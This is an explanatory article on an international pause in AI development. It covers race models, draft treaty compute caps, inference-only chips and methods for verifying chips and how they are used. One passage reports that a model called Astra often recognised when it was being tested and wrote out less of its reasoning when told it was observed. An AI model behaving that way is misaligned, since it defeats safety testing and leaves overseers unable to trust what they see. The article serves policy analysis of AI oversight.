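The main case assumes that once either country reaches the final level, neither country's AI can cause a catastrophe any more. Gan suggests that the winner might intervene defensively to prevent one, but says he assumed the danger would end rather than deriving it. A rival that won and kept control would therefore count as having ended the danger, however harshly it then ruled.

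His alternative assumption, which drastically changes the results, is that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country has finished its own development. The follower then has to get through the most dangerous stage itself, whatever the leader has achieved.

| What the two countries do | If the first arrival ends the danger | If both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
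| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Pausing alone now achieves very little, because the leader makes its own AI safer but the follower carries on with its weaker safety programme. A mutual pause helps more but still leaves a high risk, because the follower learns slowly during the pause and then resumes.

Much depends on what the follower knows about safety. If it learned about safety at the leader's normal rate, the 94 percent would fall to 62 percent. If it kept its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47 percent. A leader that stops alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, even with a rival it wants to beat.

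Fearon's argument favours the second assumption, because a winner that can't disarm a nuclear-armed country may not be able to make it shut down its AI laboratories either. Anthropic, for different reasons, says that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Neither was writing about Gan's model, and a winner might find a peaceful means of protection, such as much better defences or safety methods that everyone adopts. But the low figures for a leader's pause depend on the winner having such protection, and nobody has shown that it would.

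### Why a rule for one country can raise the risk for all

A government could cap the risk its own developers take instead of stopping them. Gan tests a monthly risk ceiling, which slows the leader just enough to keep its hazard under a fixed limit and moves the spare compute into safety research. The ceiling cuts the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent when a rival is racing.

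The timing of the delay explains this. In the model, danger rises steeply with capability, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale. A developer at full speed crosses that half in about three months. The ceiling therefore slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is already very capable.

The follower has no ceiling, so while the leader advances slowly, the follower keeps copying and doing its own research until it has almost caught up. The world then has two highly capable systems instead of one, the second with a weaker safety programme, and must wait longer for the leader to finish and end the danger. The follower's share of the global probability rises from 13 percentage points to 47, while the leader's falls only from 67 to 49.

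The timing of the delay matters more than the amount of caution. Gan also tries a rule that holds the leader's capability research to 5 percent of its compute and sets aside 25 percent for safety from the beginning. The rule spreads the delay over the whole period, and the global probability falls to 41 percent.

The ceiling also does harm only if the first arrival ends the danger. If the danger lasts until both countries finish their own development, delaying the leader doesn't prolong it, and the probability is 99 percent with or without the ceiling.

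### Acquiescence, agreement or coercion

The "rival AI deployment problem" is an older framing of the choice. In it, a government has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it sees this as a threat. The government can acquiesce, reach an agreement before the deployment, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

A rival's win depends on the losing country acquiescing. Such acquiescence has some precedent, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring the atomic bomb and later the hydrogen bomb. But great powers often react strongly to threats to their security or status, so a plan that relies on the loser staying calm is risky.

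Coercion could start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage or the threat of military strikes. Governments tried much of this against Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015, which the United States later left, and the Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many Iranian centrifuges. Such measures usually delay a determined country without stopping it, and each failure makes a more dangerous measure more likely.

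In this framing, the agreement is that nobody deploys advanced AI until its builders can prove it is aligned, and that the major states settle beforehand what it will be used for. States would accept medical research more easily than an AI built to promote one country's ideology. A verified pause gives them time to meet both conditions, but a treaty that only bans training would leave the AI's uses unsettled.

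All three responses assume that a government knows how far its rival has got. The Soviet bomb came sooner than Washington expected, and in the late 1950s Washington thought the Soviet Union had many more missiles than it actually had. Mistakes in either direction could be worse with AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Her argument is much stronger against a long pause that nobody can check than against one with working inspections.

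Barnett and Scher compare a similar set of four scenarios. The first combines a global halt with an "Off Switch", their name for the technical and legal means of imposing a halt. In the second, the US government runs a project to build superintelligence and dominate everyone else. In the third, governments leave private companies mostly alone, much as they did in 2025. In the fourth, countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far. They rate each scenario on four dangers.

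| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the opinions of two people who already favour a halt, but they call the halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and they accept that someone could abuse the power to switch off AI for authoritarian ends. The national project gets the worst ratings because it can fail in so many ways. It has to stay ahead of China, keep its models out of terrorists' hands, avoid a war and build an aligned system. It must then turn that system into a decisive advantage without its own leaders using it to seize power.

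The table has no row for an American pause that China ignores, but Barnett and Scher consider a halt by the United States alone. They think it could work for a short time if the American lead is large. The sacrifice would signal that Washington takes the danger seriously, and the halt would leave some months to negotiate. They don't expect it to stay stable in the long run.

They are also unsure whether mutual threats of sabotage would last. Each country would need to see what its rivals were building and be able to wreck it before it gave them a decisive advantage. That could take so much coordination that the standoff would resemble an agreed halt, with each country closely watching the others' laboratories.

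## What an agreement would have to stop

Before countries can monitor one another's AI laboratories, they have to agree on what the laboratories may not do. A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Detailed proposals would therefore forbid something earlier and easier to measure, such as very large training runs or the manufacture of a particular kind of chip.

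Researchers published three designs for such an agreement between November 2025 and October 2026. One would hold new models below the present frontier, perhaps for decades. Another would let AI improve slowly to the level of top human experts before stopping it. The newest would stop frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories make.

### A cap on training and a ban on better methods

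The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on the following limits.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Banned |
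| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP (the "Strict Post-training Threshold") | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Small training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

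An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

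Many existing models are already over the cap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave room for algorithms to improve, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. People could keep using the old models, many of which anyone can download. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from making those models much stronger.

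A developer who wanted to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Because a compute cap does nothing about better algorithms, the treaty also restricts four kinds of research:

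- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or let developers build it with much less compute
- methods for training across many scattered sites or for getting around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Work on particular applications would stay legal. A drug company could still build a model to search for new medicines, and a carmaker could still train driving software. With special permission, some of these training runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

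The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would decide only by consensus. A technical body under the council would oversee the chips and training runs. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the same FLOP limits but put an international agency in charge, under a 15-member council that could decide by majority vote. The newer arrangement gives the United States and China more reason to join, but it reduces other countries' influence over decisions.

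### Slow progress, then a stop at expert level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario whose authors offer it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. They call the recommended course Plan A. It is the "verified slowdown" that Axios covered, and it delays superintelligence from 2030, when the authors' story would otherwise have it arrive, to 2040. The main steps are these:

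1. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal, and each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. Developers everywhere stop all new training runs while governments negotiate. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they would probably confirm this by checking that chips are doing only inference.
3. Training resumes under a joint regime called "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Companies in several countries build stronger models slowly, under supervision.
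4. Around 2035, AI matches the best human experts at almost all tasks, and governments stop nearly all further increases in its abilities.
5. In 2040, development continues to superintelligence.

Plan A mainly forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better successors faster than people can check them. It allows far more than the MIRI treaty does. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown that still involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

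The temporary stop in step 2 doesn't need a FLOP threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists, as one option, a rule that American companies use all their compute for inference. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, lists a milder rule that reserves 80 percent of compute for customers and leaves 20 percent for research and development. The milder rule is simple, but it only slows progress. If a company doubled its chips every year, the compute it could use for research would double too.

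Plan A restarts training because its supporters don't expect any halt to last. A long pause gives some country more time to build superintelligence in secret, so they want to slow down only while doing so helps safety research catch up with AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues think safety research might need more than five years, and want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. The disagreement is over whether alignment is harder to achieve than a lasting treaty, and there is little evidence about how hard either is.

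The plan's last step is its most debatable. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes the long-term aim as handing control to AI systems that people are fairly sure have human interests at heart, and says the scenario seems to avoid calling this wise. A permanent handover would be a loss of human control even if the AI turned out to be kind.

### A pause built into the chips

Fithian, Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper published in October 2026. Governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, rather than police each training run. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a co-author say the pause could last a decade or more.

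Factories would switch to making inference-only chips. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while inference only reads them, so a chip can be good at one and nearly useless for the other. Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict some operations needed for training, and that engineers could also make them run only models approved under safety standards. Meanwhile, governments would find and register the old chips, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as replacements arrived.

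The Toronto company Taalas already makes an extreme version of such a chip, the HC1, which has a single small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, etched permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for one user, 74 times as many as a leading Nvidia chip, though nobody had published an independent test. The HC1 also has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, so even these weights are not completely fixed. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites an August 2026 news report that the chipmaker AMD had bought Taalas.

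Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, whereas a frontier model may have a trillion and would take about 125 chips at the HC1's density. A chip tied to one model also goes out of date quickly, which is the bigger commercial problem today. A pause would remove that problem, because the approved models would stay the best available for years.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace what people already own. For its first few years, a hardwired pause would therefore depend on monitoring existing chips, much as the MIRI treaty does.

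The pause could last ten years only if both the United States and China agreed to it. They would also need the cooperation of the countries that control the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based. Scientists who needed training-capable chips could use them in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their work openly.

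### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

How fast a fixed cap weakens depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a training run at a cap of C can produce a model that would have needed this much compute at the start:

C × r^t

If r is 3, then after five years a training run at the cap can produce a model that would originally have needed 3^5 = 243 times as much compute. A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP would by then allow models as capable as those a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced on the day the treaty took effect.

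Scher and colleagues use this threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study of past trends by Ho and colleagues. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The tenfold column below only illustrates a middle case.

| Years with a fixed cap | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 10 times | 60 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 100 times | 3,600 times |
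| 3 | 27 times | 1,000 times | 216,000 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 100,000 times | 778 million times |

By a rough estimate, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra while staying under the MIRI cap after about six years at the threefold rate, or about 19 months at the sixtyfold rate. The estimate assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 chips, as Fithian thinks, and that they were H100s running at half their top speed for five months. They would then have done about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 650 times the cap. OpenAI's chips were probably faster than H100s, but even if they did ten times as much computation, the wait would grow by only about two years at the threefold rate and seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

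Progress would probably slow during a pause, however, because researchers test many new ideas by running large experiments. One commenter in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that were right, and a pause stopped all of that progress, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to a factor of 3^0.1, or about 1.12. After five years the cap would have loosened only 1.7-fold, or 7.7-fold at the high rate. The commenter gave no source for the 90 percent, so the calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on a number that nobody has established.

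### Lowering the cap or slowing the research

Governments could keep the permitted level of ability constant by lowering the cap as fast as algorithms improve:

C(t) = C₀/r^t

At the threefold rate, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty would then ban training that 16 H100s can do in a week, which anyone could do without permission when the treaty began. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At the sixtyfold rate, the training cap would reach 10^22 FLOP in 14 months, and the cluster limit would reach one chip in 8 months.

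Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small for governments to regulate. The paper it introduces, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), gives some reason for hope about newly made chips. Smuggling gets easier when a cheat needs fewer chips, but the paper identifies no cluster size at which supply controls fail altogether.

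Each reduction in the cap would also need political agreement. Under the MIRI treaty, either the United States or China could veto a permanent cut, and the old, higher limit would return after thirty days. Negotiators could avoid this by scheduling automatic cuts in the treaty, so that either country would need the other's consent to stop them.

Even a good schedule works only for steady improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar advance could come during a pause with little warning. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

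Limits on research would slow the rate of improvement. If they reduced it from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of 7.6 over five years instead of 243, and governments that wanted to hold ability constant would have 11 years before the cap had to fall to 10^22. They could also combine the two methods, since slower research would allow smaller cuts to the cap.

Gains in training efficiency would also undermine the hardwired pause. If matching Astra takes 100,000 chips today, then after ten years it would take about two of the same chips for the same number of months if efficiency tripled every year, or about 1,700 if it grew 1.5-fold. Its proponents accept that the length of the pause depends on these gains. With research unrestricted, the pause would require retiring almost every training-capable chip in the world before the decade was out, including some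 bought for other purposes.

Some research, such as work on distributed training, threatens the checks on an agreement more than it raises capability. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if communication between them caused no delay. Today it would cause long delays, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Barnett classes advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. The case for banning this research early is therefore stronger than the case for banning AI research in general.

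Research limits have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues call them controversial and normally a bad idea. In the United States, a 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI research is also much more widespread than nuclear weapons design ever was.

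Plan A would instead make the algorithms public, while still trying to slow progress in them. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that openness could be fatal, because somebody might find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas, and he wanted the US and China to station experts in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but said he was open to stricter limits if there was political will and the drawbacks could be reduced. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme both governments would have the dangerous method, and either could use it secretly.

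That last point is good, but publication has the same weakness and extends it to everyone with enough chips. The more chips there are, the worse a leak would be. Plan A lets the world's stock of computing power grow, so a sudden breakthrough could be used at enormous scale. One commenter preferred to restrict the chip supply severely, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and guessed that this alone might give the world 15 to 30 more years.

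### What existing models could still do

A ban on new training lets existing models keep running, so it doesn't remove Gan's "state hazard", the danger from systems already in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to restrict inference, and rules about training matter less.

Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before that point, because policing what people do with a model is more intrusive than counting chips in a training run. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is more than a year old, and a treaty signed today would pause development with stronger models already built.

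An agreement might also freeze models whose safety nobody can vouch for. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe. A chip that runs only approved models would help only if the officials who approve the models have tests they can trust.

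Existing models can also help build their successors. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than going from 60 to 80. The more advanced AI is when a pause begins, the less time other countries have to stop one that cheats.

This is a strong objection to Plan A's stop in 2035. AI that matches top experts at almost every task can presumably do the work of top AI researchers, and a country that cheated could set thousands of copies to work on the next model. Supporters can reply that the same copies could spend five years on safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems of this kind could solve the alignment problem quickly, or that people could trust their answers. If they are right, stopping at expert level would create most of the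 danger without helping safety research much.

Inference-only chips partly deal with this, because a model running on them couldn't efficiently train a successor. But it could still propose a better training algorithm in plain text, for somebody with old chips to try. None of the three designs entirely prevents existing models from improving without training. For example, the MIRI treaty's research rules don't cover methods such as better prompting, which get better results from a model without changing its weights.

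### What a halt would cost

People who use AI today would lose very little on the first day of a pause. Rodriguez argues that businesses and scientists have barely begun to use the models they have, so they could keep finding new uses for years. This is a fair answer to the worry that governments would switch off ChatGPT, but it leaves out the benefits stronger models would have brought. Scher and colleagues count those lost benefits among the drawbacks of their treaty, along with losses for industry and financial markets.

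The size of the market losses would depend partly on what investors expected to happen after the pause. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) considers a two-year international pause starting in 2028, during which people expect development to resume in 2030 but can only guess how fast. Companies might keep building data centres if they expected development to restart soon, but they would have much less reason to do so under a treaty that could last for decades.

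A pause on new frontier models could also enrich the companies that own the best existing ones, because they would face no new challengers. The article in Mint warns that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

The most serious harm from a pause would be lost lives, if superintelligence could cure diseases that people cannot. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. A very generous assumption is that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would then be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 7.5 points.

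In Gan's main simulation, the second year of a mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 points, far more than this test requires. The fourth year lowers it by only 0.8 points, which is about the minimum required. The comparison is loose because Gan's catastrophes include some that people would survive, but it suggests that the first years of a pause are much easier to justify than the later ones, unless one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Someone who puts the total risk from AI below one percent would not consider even a two-year pause justified. The accelerationists who attacked Plan A in Semafor's account may well put the risk that low.

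A less demanding approach would be to prepare now and restrict later. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments define in advance how far AI research can be automated before it poses severe risks. If companies crossed that line, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and spreading the benefits of existing AI. Even then, Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and a limit that takes effect after it does would have to control every copy already in use.

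## Verifying chips and what they are used for

Chips are the best thing to check for evidence that a country has paused, because frontier training needs so many of them, whereas code and data take up little space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that governments can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that owners used their declared computing as they claim, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. That leaves four questions to answer:

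- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
- Does anyone have a large undeclared data centre, or many small ones working together?

A country that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of undeclared data centres, the system would be only about 40 percent reliable against such a country.

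Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. At half their top speed, 5,000 H100s would do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, which is 20 times the training cap in the MIRI treaty. Fewer than 300 H100s could reach the cap in the same time. The methods below are therefore better suited to a pause that freezes AI near the present frontier than to one that sets the limit far below it.

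### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Chip accounting is a kind of bookkeeping. Every chip a factory has made should be in a declared facility, in a small holding that the treaty exempts, or destroyed. Whatever is left over is missing:

Missing = made − declared − exempt − destroyed

Suppose factories have made a million chips. Inspectors find 940,000 in declared facilities, and records account for 15,000 in exempt holdings and 30,000 destroyed. The other 15,000, or 1.5 percent, are missing. Plan A would leave the same share untracked, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary that describes tracking 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". Such accounting shows how many chips are missing but not where they are or what they are being used for. Whether 1.5 percent is tolerable depends on how many chips the world has and how little computing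 a dangerous project would need.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, so inspectors have few places to watch. Counting data centres is also becoming less useful, because better methods for distributed training will let developers train one model across many separate sites.

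Inspectors could start counting chips at the factory by recording each new one under a hard-to-copy identity number. Sales records would then link each chip to its buyer. The United States could collect these records for American chips without waiting for a treaty, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track where American chips are sold. Buyers would declare the chips they own and the buildings that house them. When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors would confirm that it has been destroyed.

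Inspectors can check the declarations in person. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, with visits to data centres to count chips and install security cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans during construction so that the finished site has no hidden rooms.

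Inspectors could check a random sample of declared chips instead of counting every one. If 1.5 percent of those chips were not where their owner claimed, a sample of 300 would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But this check would not detect undeclared chips.

The count is least reliable for older chips. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. No government had agreed to track those chips from the factory. They think inspectors could perhaps establish later who owns many existing chips and where they are. Until then, the starting figure in the sum above would be an estimate, and the number of missing chips would be no more accurate than that.

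A chip could also report its location remotely. Several servers around the world would each send it a message, and the chip would reply with a digital signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. These distances show which part of the world a chip is in but not which building. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before a rival state could rely on the method.

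### Why large sites are easier to find

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts. At that rating, sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Ten thousand draw 7 megawatts, and 100,000 draw 70 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. Cooling and other equipment add to the total. A large site therefore needs a substantial grid connection or its own power plant, and a way to remove the heat.

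Satellites can photograph a data center's construction and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show its heat. Electricity records help narrow the search, but many industries use a lot of power. Photographs also can't show what a chip is calculating. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public records and financial audits as supplements that can direct inspectors to a suspicious building.

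A big project also involves more people and more suppliers. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so several companies are likely to know about a large order. Developers credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, 529 with Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 with Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

None of these methods works well on a small cluster, which is why MIRI, in its proposed treaty, was confident about finding 10,000 chips but not 100. Distributed training makes the problem worse. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones,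 and the power and satellite evidence becomes much less useful.

### Six ways to check what chips are doing

Counting the chips in a building doesn't show an inspector whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to find out.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show | Readiness |
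|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's record of the code and data it ran | A signed certificate describing the work | Anything reliable, if the chip has a security flaw | On sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | Matches and mismatches with the declared work | Work whose data never cross a tap | Ordinary taps are on sale, but treaty versions need engineering |
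| Physical sensors and sample reruns | Power and temperature readings, with the declared code and data | An estimate of total computing, and whether reruns give the same results | Jobs smaller than the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Confidential reports of violations | Compliance, because silence proves little | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Answers to questions on agreed subjects | Admissions and inconsistencies | Whether a consistent story is true | Could start soon |
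| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked data | Leads and evidence | Findings that other countries can easily check | Already in use |

Combining verification approaches helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three such approaches that each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 94 percent chance, since a violation would go undetected only if all three missed it. Two devices with the same design flaw would give much less protection than this calculation implies.

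Security features in the chip offer the most detailed evidence of how it is used. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can log every job and sign the log with the chip's secret key. A related feature, confidential computing, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights, and without the model's owner seeing or altering the test.

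Companies already sell early versions of tools for verifying chips and what they are used for. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how a chip can prove to outsiders that it is a real Nvidia product. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group, Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips could also report how a data centre has connected them. This would be useful evidence because training a frontier model requires very fast links between chips.

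The main problem is that the inspected country owns the chips and may have made them. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this difficulty, because both countries can vet a simple device and attach it to existing chips. Power meters, for example, let inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare the total with the work its owner declared. If a site has 10,000 H100s and the estimate has a 3 percent margin of error, the margin is equivalent to 300 chips working full time. At half their top speed, those chips would reach the MIRI treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about eleven weeks. The same margin would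 matter much less under an agreement that banned only runs the size of Astra's, because such a run would take those 300 chips more than a century.

Sensors on every chip would give the smallest margin of error, but factories would have to produce millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Rerunning a sample without exposing secrets

A meter measures how much work a chip did but gives little information about what the work was. To find out, inspectors can rerun a job using its declared code and data and see if the results match. But the code and data include a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a government's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, proposes a way to run this check when neither country trusts the other's computers.

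The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to recover the data. The process has five steps:

1. Network taps copy the data going in and out of a group of servers and calculate a hash for each batch. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
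2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner puts the matching data into a guarded room inside its own data centre, with no outside connection except a few tightly controlled links. The room contains at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
4. Each set recalculates the hashes, which shows whether the owner has changed the data since the tap recorded it. Each then reruns the job and checks it against the rules.
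5. If all the sets agree, they release a very short result, such as a pass or the hashes of the suspicious data.

The owner fails the check if it can't supply data that match a hash. A rerun that gives a different answer needs investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and both sides look for the reason.

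In this design, neither country has to trust the other's chips. Both must be able to inspect only simple parts that can't compute, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Harack and colleagues would instead build a data centre that both sides had verified and use it for confidential checks. One shared facility is easier to imagine than guarded rooms all over the world, but it requires the mutual trust in hardware that Cankaya thinks is out of reach.

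The reruns are also useful only if honest work gives the same answer twice. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and those differences can grow. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that controls the order of operations and has produced identical results from language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip. A treaty would need the same consistency across hardware from rival suppliers.

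### How many samples inspectors need

Random sampling makes the reruns affordable. Let q be the share of logged work that breaks the rules. One random sample misses the violation with probability 1 − q. If n samples are independent, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1 percent of the logged work is in violation, inspectors who check 100 samples have a 63 percent chance of catching a violation. To catch one with probability p when a fraction q of the work is in violation, they need at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) samples.

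| Share of logged work in violation | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a small share q of logged jobs is in violation, inspectors need to rerun about 3/q randomly chosen jobs for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. For the same share, a data centre that logs a billion jobs needs no more reruns than one that logs a million. If 0.1 percent of jobs are in violation, 100 reruns a day would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching one within a month.

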